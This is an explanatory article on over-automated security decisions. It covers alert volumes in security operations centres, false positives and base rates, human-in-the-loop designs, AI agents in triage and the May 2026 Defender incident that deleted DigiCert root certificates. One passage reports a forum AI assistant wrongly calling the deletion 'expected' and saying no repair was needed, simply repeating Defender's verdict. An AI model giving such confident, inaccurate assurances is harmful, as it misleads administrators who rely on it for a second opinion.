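# Over-automated security decisions: false positives, missing human review and bias in threat detection

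## What do automated security systems decide, and what can they do without a person?

Organisations defend their computers with software that scans files, emails, network traffic and logins for signs of attack. When the software classifies something as a threat, it may raise an alert for a person to read, or it may act at once by deleting a file, cutting a laptop off from the network or locking an employee out of an account. Over-automation means leaving more of these decisions to the software than its accuracy warrants. Some of the resulting errors stop legitimate work, while others let an attack through.

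Most alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles its alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) studied the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois. One network monitoring tool there raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a team of nine, and about 0.01% of them were connected to a successful attack. The site is unusual because researchers all over the world connect to its open network. Estimates for other organisations are lower and vary widely. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts the figure for enterprises at more than 3,000 alerts a day and reports that in many organisations nearly half are never investigated. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey by the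 vendor Prophet Security, gives a median of roughly 100 a day. A small team has to automate some of the work or leave some of it undone, except perhaps at the lowest of these figures.

### One login, from log entry to response

Suppose an accountant who normally works in Leeds signs in to her email from a hotel in Lisbon. The login service records the account, time, device, browser and IP address, a number that identifies the internet connection and gives a rough location.

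A detection rule compares that entry with earlier ones. Microsoft, whose Entra ID service handles logins for business accounts, lists several rules that could match:

- "New country" looks for locations that are new or rare, given where people in the organisation have been active before.
- "Atypical travel" takes two logins from distant places and compares the time between them with the time the journey would need. It leaves out obvious innocent causes, such as a VPN (a service that routes a connection through another place) or a location that colleagues use regularly. For a new user there is a learning period of 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes sooner.
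- "Unfamiliar sign-in properties" checks the address, device, browser and location against the user's own history. It stays off for at least the first five days of a new account.

Only the unfamiliar-properties check runs during the login. The two location checks run afterwards, when whoever logged in may already be reading the mail.

The alert then reaches the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects an organisation's security logs in one place and makes them searchable. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a well-configured SIEM also correlates logs from different sources and compares them with a baseline of normal activity. For instance, it could link the Lisbon login to a new mailbox rule that forwards all the accountant's email to an outside address, which would make the login look much more suspicious.

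The next step is alert triage, deciding whether to close an alert or investigate it further. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour: Tier 1 analysts do the initial triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for threats that no alert has caught. A Tier 1 analyst might check whether the laptop belongs to the company and whether the accountant is travelling. In Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, an analyst who closes an incident must choose a reason, such as "Suspicious but expected", which would fit a business trip.

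If nobody can explain the login, the analyst escalates the case to someone more senior. The response might be to disable the account, end its open sessions and reset the password.

### Flagging, closing and acting

Software can take over three separate decisions along this path, and an organisation can automate one without the others.

Flagging means deciding that an event deserves an alert. Software makes nearly all of these decisions because nobody could read the logs line by line. A wrong flag by itself wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time.

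Closing an alert means deciding that it needs no more attention, and software often makes this decision too. Microsoft lets an analyst write a rule that closes future incidents matching an exception, and the analyst can widen the exception from one IP address to a block of neighbouring addresses. *Closed Resolutions for Broad Context Detections*, documentation from the security vendor WithSecure, describes a system that automatically closes a detection if it matches an earlier false positive, after which "no further monitoring is performed".

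Something similar could happen to the Lisbon login. In *Incidents in Microsoft Sentinel Auto-Closing Without Automation Rules*, Mariano (2024) asked on Microsoft's support forum why incidents were closing on their own, most of them about unfamiliar sign-in properties. A moderator replied that this happens when the user's own action, such as completing a second login step on a phone, clears the risk. That is sensible for most travellers, but a completed second step is weaker evidence than it seems, because attackers can relay a victim's login through a malicious server and capture the resulting session, an attack included in the same Microsoft list of detections.

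When an automated security system acts, it changes something for the user or the machine, commonly by quarantining a file (moving it where it cannot run), isolating a computer from the network, disabling an account or blocking an address. Yang and colleagues report that a router at the supercomputing centre has blocked addresses behind some of the alerts since 2020 with no human involvement. Microsoft sells a broader version called automatic attack disruption. It combines signals from laptops, accounts and email into a single incident, works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and then isolates or disables them. Customers can exempt particular accounts and devices, although Microsoft advises against it.

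The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured response system may mistake a user's or machine's ordinary behaviour for an incident and isolate that user or machine, disrupting services to varying degrees.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is legitimate activity that the software judges to be a threat. A false negative is a real threat that it judges to be harmless. Take 10,000 logins, 20 of them by attackers, and a detector that flags 100 (the numbers are invented):

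| | Attacker's login | Legitimate login |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 85 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives) | 9,895 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are real threats, here 15 out of 100, or 15%. Recall is the share of real threats that the detector flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. A more sensitive setting usually raises recall and lowers precision. When attacks are rare, a detector can be right about nearly every login and still have poor precision, as in this table.

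Precision and recall help in interpreting vendors' claims. Microsoft states that it keeps the precision of its automatic containment, which it calls confidence, at 99% or higher, measured on its own production data. If this is accurate, up to one containment in a hundred affects something legitimate. The figure does not show what share of attacks the system misses, which depends on recall. Data on recall are rare, but the supercomputing centre provides some from a tiny sample. The network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with them.

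Analysts also separate the 85 legitimate logins into benign triggers and rule failures. In a benign trigger, the rule works as its author intended but the activity is innocent, as when the accountant logged in from a new country. Expel, a firm that handles alerts for other companies, describes a rule failure in which a rule flagged a login as coming from outside the United States when the address was in Kentucky. Both cases fall in the same cell of the table but need different fixes. An engineer can correct the Kentucky rule, but the Lisbon rule needs additional information, such as a travel calendar.

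Benign triggers seem to be the bigger problem. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners, who attributed most of their so-called false positives to benign triggers. In Yang and colleagues' data, benign triggers made up 49% of all alerts, and failed attacks caused another 27% or more. Yang and colleagues count benign triggers separately from false positives, but many products and surveys combine the two, so false-positive rates from different sources are often not comparable.

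### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. If the software proposes disabling the accountant's account, an analyst approves or refuses. The account stays open until the analyst decides, whether the accountant or a thief is using it.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. Microsoft's attack disruption works this way. It disables the account first, and SOC staff then see what happened in a yellow banner on the incident page and can undo it. With a human out of the loop, the action or closure takes effect and nobody reviews it in time to change the outcome, if anyone reviews it at all. The supercomputing centre's blocking router comes close to this, as does an alert that is closed automatically and no longer monitored.

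Whether people are on the loop or out of it depends on staffing as much as on the product. A bank with analysts working overnight is on the loop, while a small firm that runs the same software without night staff is out of it until morning. Even when a person must approve an action, they may simply accept what the system proposes (automation bias).

### From fixed rules to AI agents

The oldest automated systems use signatures and fixed rules. A signature is a pattern that matches a known malicious file or piece of traffic, and a rule is a condition on the logs, such as ten failed passwords in a minute. An analyst can read a rule and see why it matched. However, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* that static rules work poorly when workloads change or new kinds of attack appear.

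A second generation of systems added risk scores and scripted responses. Machine-learning models grade an event instead of matching it to a rule. Microsoft, for example, rates risky logins low, medium or high, according to how confident it is that someone unauthorised knows the user's credentials. Scripted responses run on SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms, which carry out playbooks, lists of steps fixed in advance for a given kind of event. A playbook that uses a risk score might be "if the risk is high, revoke the credentials and open a ticket". It runs the same way even in unusual circumstances. The Australian Signals Directorate says SOAR is usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced team and an established SIEM (security information and event management) system, and that it will never replace human responders.

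The newest systems are AI agents, which are language models that choose their own steps and use tools, such as log searches, to complete a task. An agent given the Lisbon alert might look up the device, search the mailbox for new forwarding rules, compare the hotel's address with other logins and then write a verdict. Lazer and colleagues sort AI systems into five levels of autonomy, from a single fixed response to continuous planning and learning. They rate the top level as very high risk and hard to audit.

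Agents change the decision to close a case most, because they can close cases that nobody foresaw, whereas a suppression rule covers only those its writer anticipated. Some agents also act on threats. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports the July launch of an agent that contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself when its confidence is high.

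### How widely SOCs use each in 2026

Almost all security teams use automated rules. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) surveyed 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Nearly all do alerting and triage, and 78% said that automated SIEM alerts trigger a response from their team. The survey has no figure for playbooks. It found that 79% use some AI or machine learning tool, but only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow, while the other 43% use it informally. Kohgadai's vendor survey found that 40% of 250 respondents run AI in their SOC, which is close to the 36%. This figure is well below 79% probably because many people answered that they "run" AI only if their team had adopted it formally.

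Estimates of AI agent use in security vary widely. *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026), a blog post by Dropzone AI, which sells such agents, quotes the analyst firm Gartner's estimate of 1% to 5% market penetration. MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* (2025) quotes a different Gartner figure, that 42% of security leaders are piloting or using AI agents for threat detection and response. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a vendor survey, 67% of respondents said they had "agentic AI" in their security tools.

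Most of the gap probably comes from differing definitions. The lowest figure covers only stand-alone products that investigate across many tools, the middle one includes pilots, and the highest relies on respondents' own reports of what they have. Gartner warns of "agent washing", the sale of ordinary AI features as agents, and Darktrace concedes that some respondents may have misidentified their tools. The lowest figure is therefore a better guide than the other two to how many SOCs have handed whole investigations to an agent.

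Few organisations let AI act alone. In the Darktrace survey, 14% allow it to take some remediation actions independently, 70% require human approval, and 13% accept only recommendations. Answers varied with rank, with 18% of chief information security officers reporting independent action, against 9% of threat analysts, who are closer to the work. Bromiley (2026), who works for Prophet Security, found in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* that 7% of respondents using AI describe it as fully autonomous. That survey sampled only organisations that already use AI or plan to. Both surveys cover only AI. An antivirus program that quarantines a file on a signature match also acts without approval, and few respondents would think to report it, so the share of organisations in which some software acts unapproved must be much higher than 14%.

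### Two ways to over-automate

Without human review, automated security software can act against a legitimate user or dismiss a real attack. It might disable an accountant's account, leaving her to spend her first morning in Lisbon on the phone to the help desk. If a thief logs in as her instead, using a malicious server to get through the second login step, the software might close the alert as expected behaviour without an analyst ever opening it.

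Requiring a person to approve every action guards against the first error but not the second, because a closed alert produces no action to approve. The accountant will complain within minutes, but a wrongly closed alert may go unnoticed until the damage appears. Dropzone AI calls wrongly closing an alert the worst failure an AI agent in a SOC can make.

Few teams measure either error. Bromiley found that 45% judge their AI by the time and money it saves, while 25% track recall and 17% formally track the false-positive rate. A team can't tell from the hours saved whether some of the alerts the software closed were real attacks.

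## Why are most alerts false even when the detector is accurate?

In the invented table of 10,000 logins, the detector flagged 85 of the 9,980 legitimate ones, or 0.85%, yet 85% of its 100 alerts were false. People call both figures "the false-positive rate", which causes confusion. From here on, the term means the share of legitimate events that the detector flags. This rate can be tiny while most alerts are false, because legitimate events greatly outnumber attacks.

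### The base-rate calculation

Three numbers determine precision: the recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of all events that are real threats. Flagged events come from two groups. The real threats among them make up a share of all events equal to the base rate times the recall. The legitimate ones make up a share equal to the rest of the events times the false-positive rate. Bayes' rule divides the first group by the sum of both:

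precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

If a company logs a million events a day and 100 of them are malicious, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 99 of the 100 threats. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate events, which is 9,999. Of the 10,098 alerts, 99 are real, so precision is about 1%.

Improving recall hardly changes this, since a detector that caught everything would add only one true alert. Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more. At a rate of 0.1%, precision rises to 9%. At about 0.01%, or one mistake per 10,000 legitimate events, it reaches about 50%, with roughly 99 false alerts and 99 true ones. As a rule of thumb, an alert is as likely to be true as false only when the false-positive rate is about as low as the base rate.

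Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even if a detector flagged all 20 intrusion records, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flagged a more realistic 70% of them, 58% of its alarms would be real at the same false-positive rate. In the published tests Axelsson reviewed, several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, although some, including the best signature-based system, came close to the target.

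Combining detectors can make alerts more reliable. Before any alert, the odds that an event in the example is a threat are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 99, which gives 1 to 101. If a second detector of the same quality also raises an alert, the odds are multiplied by 99 again, to roughly even, which is why security teams correlate alerts in a SIEM. However, the second multiplication is valid only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently, and often they don't. The accountant's hotel login in Lisbon sets off both the new-country rule and the unfamiliar-properties rule for the same innocent reason.

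### What counts as one event?

Axelsson acknowledges that the inputs were assumptions. The least obvious one is the choice of unit, such as an event or a session. Suppose the million events in the example belong to 10,000 sessions of 100 events each, and the 100 malicious events fall in 100 different sessions. One session in 100 is then malicious. A detector that judges whole sessions with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate raises 99 true alerts and 99 false ones. Its precision is 50% instead of 1%, for the same day's activity and the same advertised accuracy. If all 100 malicious events fall in one session, only 1 session in 10,000 is malicious and precision drops back to about 1%.

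The unit of counting matters in real data too. At the supercomputing centre, 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts were connected to successful attacks between December 2020 and July 2022. In Yang and colleagues' incident list, 1,101 of these came from a single compromised database server and the other 13 from two further attacks. The 0.01% share of true alerts therefore mostly reflects how many alerts one intruder triggered. If that intruder had triggered only a few, the share would have been far smaller, but the site would have been no safer.

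The share of true alerts also depends on what counts as a threat. Yang and colleagues count only attacks that succeeded. If failed attempts are included, the share at the same site rises from 0.01% to about 27%. A team that wants to block attackers early would reasonably include failed attempts, while a team looking for intruders already inside would not.

### Benign triggers need local knowledge

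Many false alerts are benign triggers. Tuning a detector on the event alone can't separate them from attacks, because the information needed to tell them apart is in a contract or a colleague's memory. The calculation doesn't account for this, because it treats false alerts as random mistakes that a better detector would make less often.

In interviews, practitioners gave Alahmadi and colleagues several examples of false alerts. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. Analysts at another security operations center investigated a surge of unusual network traffic until they learned that coworkers had installed a new security tool without telling them.

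Yang and colleagues went through the alert categories with two SOC analysts to identify benign triggers, and often had to ask users or administrators what a machine was for. The largest group, 2.7 million alerts, came from outside firms that the centre had hired to test its defences. Another 2.6 million were mostly notices that logging had failed, not reports of attacks. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up as a test and never documented. After this work, 24% of the alerts still had no explanation.

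The same activity can also get different verdicts in different organisations. Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, examined 707,108 real incidents from 5,340 organisations, which the organisations' own analysts had graded as true, false or benign. Within one organisation, its analysts' earlier grades for the same detector predicted the new grade 91% of the time. Across organisations, predictions from the available alert data were no better than always guessing the most common grade. Several large organisations gave every incident the same grade. Liu and Wang conclude that the grades reflect each organisation's policy, so they are a doubtful standard for judging whether a detector was right.

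### Why a vendor's accuracy may not carry over

Precision depends on the base rate of attacks, so the same detector can have different precision in different places. Developers usually test on collections with a far higher proportion of attacks than a customer would see. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020), a paper on malware detection, used 1.1 million Office documents, 41% of them malicious. A detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of nearly 99% on that collection, but only about 1% for a customer with one malicious document in 10,000.

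Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the base rate in this way, but they can still change from one site to another. Axelsson discusses a large American evaluation in which recall fell sharply on attacks the developers had not seen before, while false alarms did not increase. He suspected that false alarms stayed level because the harmless background traffic was the same in training and testing. If so, the evaluation would be a poor guide to false alarms on a network where people behave differently.

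A customer can partly address this by asking for recall and the false-positive rate separately and putting its own base rate into the formula. But few organisations know their base rate, because undetected attacks are missing from their records. A customer can estimate precision directly by testing the detector on its own traffic and having analysts check a sample of the alerts.

### Measured shares of false alerts

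The best-known figure, 99%, appears in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' 2022 study and comes from one lead analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The researchers also surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. One respondent said that 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated were legitimate, and another said 50 in 200. Senior managers chose whom to approach, and five of the seven SOCs in the interviews were British. The study is good evidence about why practitioners distrust alerts, but it can't establish how many alerts are false in general.

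*ADR* (2026) describes a production system that looks for attacks and data leaks in a company's use of AI agents. Software screens the agents' sessions and passes suspicious ones to analysts. The analysts judged 34% of these sessions to be true positives, 17% to be correct detections of harmless activity (mainly by the company's own security testers), and 49% to be false positives. Most of the false positives were long, complicated sessions, such as an agent analysing a large body of code.

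The other measurement, in The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), is much bleaker. It uses a vendor's data on 16.9 million alerts, about 73,000 of which were set off by AI tools. The vendor classed 94.1% of these AI-triggered alerts as noise, 5.8% as real security risks, such as a coding agent running with its safeguards off, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. Coding agents routinely open command shells, read stored passwords and download packages, much as an intruder does. AI-triggered alerts were only 0.43% of the total, but their number grew by 685% between February and June. The vendor classified the alerts itself and has an interest in describing a growing problem.

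The gap between 34% and 0.02% is weak evidence of which detector is better, because *ADR* counts what was left after software had screened the sessions, while the vendor counts every AI-related alert. The figures also cover different threats. A false-alert percentage is hard to interpret without knowing at what stage the alerts were counted. Still, both the arithmetic and the measurements suggest that real attacks are a small minority of unscreened alerts.

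### Moving the threshold

Many detectors give each event a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false alerts, but it also removes some true ones, because some attacks look fairly ordinary. Here is how that might go for the company with a million events and 100 threats a day (the rates are invented):

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Missed threats | Precision |
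|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1 | 1% |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 10 | 8% |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 40 | 38% |
| Very high | 30% | 0.001% | 30 | 10 | 70 | 75% |

Which of these rows is best depends on how much harm a missed threat does compared with a false alert, and on how many alerts the team can read. Axelsson points out that signatures involve the same trade-off, since a more general signature catches more variants of an attack but also more innocent activity.

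In practice, high precision can come with low recall. Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, report 87% precision and 41% recall for a Microsoft model that grades incidents, and 99% precision and 62% recall for one that recommends responses. They write that full automation is often impractical because it needs confidence of around 99% to avoid disabling important systems by mistake.

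Some false positives score so high that no reasonable threshold will remove them. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* assembled 58 such files. Raising the threshold enough to clear them would have meant calling almost every file benign.

Teams therefore often write an exclusion, which makes a rule ignore a specific circumstance. For example, a public rule that detects the deletion of Windows Defender's scheduled tasks fired whenever Defender upgraded itself, so a maintainer excluded actions by machine accounts. The fix was sensible, but it also makes the rule miss an attacker who deletes the tasks using a machine account.

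Exclusions tend to stay in place once added. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) traced nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules, using a program that they checked against hand-labelled examples. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% were still in force after three years, and they lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a given attack technique. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on a file's path by choosing the right file name. It is unknown how many exclusions companies add to their own copies, but they face the same incentives. The person who adds an exclusion has fewer alerts to review that day, and no one is responsible for removing it later.

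### Alert fatigue and the pressure to automate

If each alert takes ten minutes to review, about 210 people would need a full eight-hour shift to get through the 10,098 alerts in the worked example and find the 99 threats. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in SOCs, uses 1,000 alerts a day for a large enterprise, which would still take about 21 people at the same rate. Real teams are usually smaller, so they skim alerts or leave them unread. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites earlier work in which large organisations saw up to 232 incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them.

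Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and judgement that follows from a long stream of mostly false alerts. Ndichu and colleagues break it into three quantities that a SOC could measure: the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that nobody decides on, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Fatigue sets in when any of these exceeds what the site can tolerate. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert or reading only those that a tool marks as severe, so they can miss an attack that triggered one of the alerts they skipped.

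The evidence for fatigue is stronger outside security than within it. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff in 2000 and relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, where operators stopped trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which introduced a platform for such experiments on security staff, notes that few had appeared by then. It cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common. By contrast, the 18 SOC staff interviewed by Kokulu and colleagues did not regard false positives as a major problem. Differing definitions may explain part of the disagreement, since an analyst who considers a benign trigger a correct alert will not report it as a false positive, even if it takes just as long to close.

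False alerts can lead staff to ignore real alarms and switch off automated responses, as the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target shows. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a newly installed tool detected the malware, and a security operations center (SOC) in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff ignored it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common because teams that see many false positives do not trust a tool to act without disrupting the business.

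Ranking alerts is a more limited form of automation. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim describe a Microsoft system that sorts the queue by urgency and leaves the verdict to analysts. Analysts' limited time still creates a threshold, because the alerts ranked too low for them to reach go unread.

Many SOCs now feel pushed to automate more. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as analysing incidents. They were still very willing to adopt the models and said competitive pressure left them few alternatives. Their main worry had shifted from false positives to real attacks that a team might miss by relying too much on the model. All had used language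 models before, so the sample probably leans towards adopters.

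## What happens when security software removes or blocks something legitimate?

A false alert wastes an analyst's time. If the software also blocks or removes the file, link or message it wrongly flagged, the people who needed it lose access. When the mistake comes from the software's maker, this can happen at many organisations on the same day.

On 3 May 2026, administrators in many countries found Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, reporting a trojan (malware disguised as something harmless) called Cerdigent. Defender had flagged two legitimate certificates that Windows uses to decide which websites and programs to trust, and on some computers it had already deleted them.

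### What a root certificate does

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site sends a certificate, a small file that identifies a particular cryptographic key as the bank's. Anyone could write such a file, so an issuer signs it digitally. The issuer's own certificate is usually signed by a higher issuer, and the chain ends at a root certificate, which has no issuer above it. Windows trusts the roots on a list stored on the computer, called the trust store. The roots belong to companies called certificate authorities, and DigiCert is one of the largest. Software makers sign their programs in the same way, so Windows can check who published an installer and whether anyone has altered it.

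If a root certificate disappears from the store, certificate chains that depend on it fail, even though nothing is wrong with the websites or programs that use them. Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, in *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026), lists browser warnings, failed signature checks on legitimate software and interrupted company services among the possible results. According to Patch Day Alert's *Cerdigent was a false positive. Check what Defender actually removed*, some failures would appear only days later because Windows remembers chains it has checked recently.

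Defender has good reason to watch the trust store, because a criminal who adds their own root certificate can impersonate websites to that computer and read its encrypted traffic. VPNCentral's *Microsoft Defender false positive flags DigiCert root certificates as malware* notes that alerts about the store alarm administrators for this reason. Deleting a malicious root is the correct response, but these two roots were genuine.

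### How two genuine roots became a trojan

In early April, attackers contacted DigiCert's support staff through the customer chat and sent them a malicious ZIP file disguised as a screenshot. ThreatLocker's *DigiCert compromise precedes widespread Microsoft Defender false positives* reports that security software quarantined the file on one computer but missed it on another, where DigiCert had deployed the software badly. From the second computer, the attackers reached an internal support portal and collected codes that let them obtain code-signing certificates in the names of real companies.

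DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, declaring them no longer valid. It linked 27 of them to the attackers and revoked the other 33 as a precaution, according to its incident report, which Neowin's *Microsoft Defender flagging "Cerdigent" trojan malware on Windows 11, Server PCs worldwide* quotes. Some of the 27 had been used to sign Zhong Stealer, a program that steals information. Revocation is a narrow remedy because everything else under the same root keeps working.

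Microsoft also added a detection to Defender to catch the malware itself. In a statement that ThreatLocker reproduces, it says it "immediately added detections for malware" after reports of compromised certificates. However, Microsoft's threat page dates the detection to 30 April, 13 days after DigiCert's last revocation on 17 April. Unless Microsoft heard about the certificates late, it had some time for testing.

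The detection was too broad. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that it matched the cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of two roots, DigiCert Assured ID Root CA and DigiCert Trusted Root G4. How those fingerprints got into a malware detection is not public, although Airlock Digital's *When Certificate Trust Fails* says Microsoft promised a preliminary and a final report. One possible clue is that two of the four issuers of the revoked certificates have "DigiCert Trusted G4" in their names. One guess is that someone extracting features from malware samples accidentally picked up a certificate higher in the chain, since a signed program usually carries part of its certificate chain with it.

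Accounts also differ on when the damage began. ThreatLocker traces the fault to an update of 30 April and concludes that Defender was removing certificates for three days. PiunikaWeb and Airlock Digital blame an update of 3 May, and Patch Day Alert cites a security researcher who timed its release at about 04:00 UTC. The later date fits the complaints better, because people would probably have noticed a fault on nearly every Windows computer on the Friday and Saturday in between. Perhaps Microsoft published the detection on 30 April, but it began to match the root certificates only with the 3 May update.

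### Sunday, 3 May

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 04:00 | The faulty update starts reaching computers |
| 11:33 | A user asks on Microsoft's support forum whether the alert is false |
| 11:54 | An AI assistant on the forum answers another user that the deletion is expected |
| 12:38 | A forum user finds a deleted certificate on DigiCert's public list |
| 15:14 | A volunteer moderator reports that a new update fixes the problem |
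| 16:11 | Microsoft notifies business customers |

Hussain (2026) posted the clearest record of a deletion in *'Cerdigent' high-severity malware was detected*, a support forum question asking why this was happening. The log shows Defender's engine, running with full system privileges, deleting both roots from the Windows registry and recording the result as "Quarantined successful".

The forum's AI assistant answered in under 20 seconds. It called the behaviour "expected", explained how malware tampers with root certificates, and concluded that the computer needed no further repair. The general explanation was sound, but the assistant assumed that Defender had found a trojan. About 45 minutes after the original question, another user, Sunil Vishwakarma, looked up the fingerprint of one of the deleted certificates on DigiCert's website and found it among the official roots.

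The assistant was more cautious in the earlier thread, *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha* (Sandlund, 2026), where it said it had no information that this detection was a known false positive and described how to report one. Two days after the fix, when another user asked on the same forum whether the alert was false (Hollar, 2026), the assistant still answered that it could be real or false and advised keeping the item in quarantine. An administrator seeking a second opinion on Defender got little more than Defender's own verdict.

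Some people on the forum did better. One user in Sandlund's thread ran two other security products alongside Defender and noticed that neither had raised an alert, although all three usually did when a threat was real. Another mistakenly thought Microsoft was deliberately removing root certificates that criminals had exploited, which was a reasonable reading of the news about DigiCert.

*Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that some organisations took the alert as a sign of an active infection and rebuilt whole systems. Other administrators spent hours diagnosing failed services before they found the cause, according to Notebookcheck's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert certificates as malware*. Rebuilding can be the right response to a real trojan that has tampered with the trust store, though it looks excessive here in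 hindsight.

### The repair, and how many computers needed it

Defender had quarantined the root certificates, so it still had copies. Microsoft's corrected update, version 1.449.430.0, stopped the false detection, and Defender then put the certificates back in the trust store. PiunikaWeb found users reporting restorations that same evening, before Microsoft had commented publicly.

Microsoft then confirmed that the alerts were false and said it had cleaned them up, so customers only needed to install the update. In *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* (Hanspal, 2026), DigiCert attributed the problem to Microsoft's detection logic and said the roots remained secure. It described the April break-in as a separate event. That is accurate for the roots, but Microsoft wrote the detection because of the break-in.

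Administrators in organisations that restrict updates had to check by hand that the certificates had returned. On a network with no internet connection, they might have to copy the certificates from a healthy machine. Notebookcheck also mentions users who still saw the alert on a later version. One of the forum's moderators, triptotokyo-5840 (2026), in *Trojan:Win32/Cerdigent.A!dha*, still saw it on 8 May with Defender up to date, though this may have been an old entry in Defender's history, not a new detection.

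There is no public figure for how many computers were affected. Nearly all Windows systems have both root certificates, but a computer was affected only if it was on and received the faulty update before the corrected one replaced it. One participant in a user forum thread, *Windows Defender Threat Detected*, had left his PCs off during that period and found both certificates in place. Many office computers were probably off too, since it was a Sunday.

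Even a count of alerts would not show how much harm the error did, because some computers raised the alert without losing a certificate, and others must have lost one and got it back before any program needed it. ThreatLocker describes a heavy impact on secure connections and signature checks, but it names no affected organisation and sells a rival approach to security. The reports of rebuilt systems also lack names and numbers. The deletions are well documented, but the outages are not and may have been modest.

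### Blocked links and missing email

Four months later, a different product in the Defender family blocked links to Google. Safe Links, a feature of Microsoft's business email and office software, rewrites the web addresses in incoming email so that it can check the destination when someone clicks. On 2 September 2026, BleepingComputer reported that Microsoft had classified legitimate Google addresses as malicious, so people who clicked got a warning page. Copying the link into a browser did not help, presumably because the copied address was the rewritten one.

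The same misclassification also created work for security teams. Blocked links could raise alerts in Defender's portal and in Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM. WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026) describes a flood of these alerts. To an analyst, it would have looked as if colleagues were clicking on malicious links.

TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* says the incident lasted about seven and a half hours. Its end time of 10:17 UTC is probably wrong, because BleepingComputer reported that Microsoft first acknowledged the problem at 10:30, and WinFuture still described it as unresolved that evening. Microsoft classed the incident as an "advisory", a label it typically uses for problems of limited scope, and did not say how many customers were affected. The harm was probably small for most people, since they could still open Google by typing its address.

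Wrongly quarantined email can do more damage because the recipient may never learn that it exists. BleepingComputer's report lists several such errors in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. In 2025 a machine-learning model marked messages from Gmail accounts as spam, and in a separate incident the anti-spam systems quarantined some users' legitimate email. In February 2026 another fault quarantined legitimate messages as phishing and prevented users from sending or receiving email.

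The report doesn't include how many messages went missing or what happened to them. When software blocks a link, the user sees a warning and can complain. If a filter quarantines a job offer or an invoice, the sender may assume it arrived, and the recipient gets no warning unless the organisation sends notices of quarantined mail. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of how often filters quarantine legitimate email, and a filter could keep making this mistake for some time before anyone noticed.

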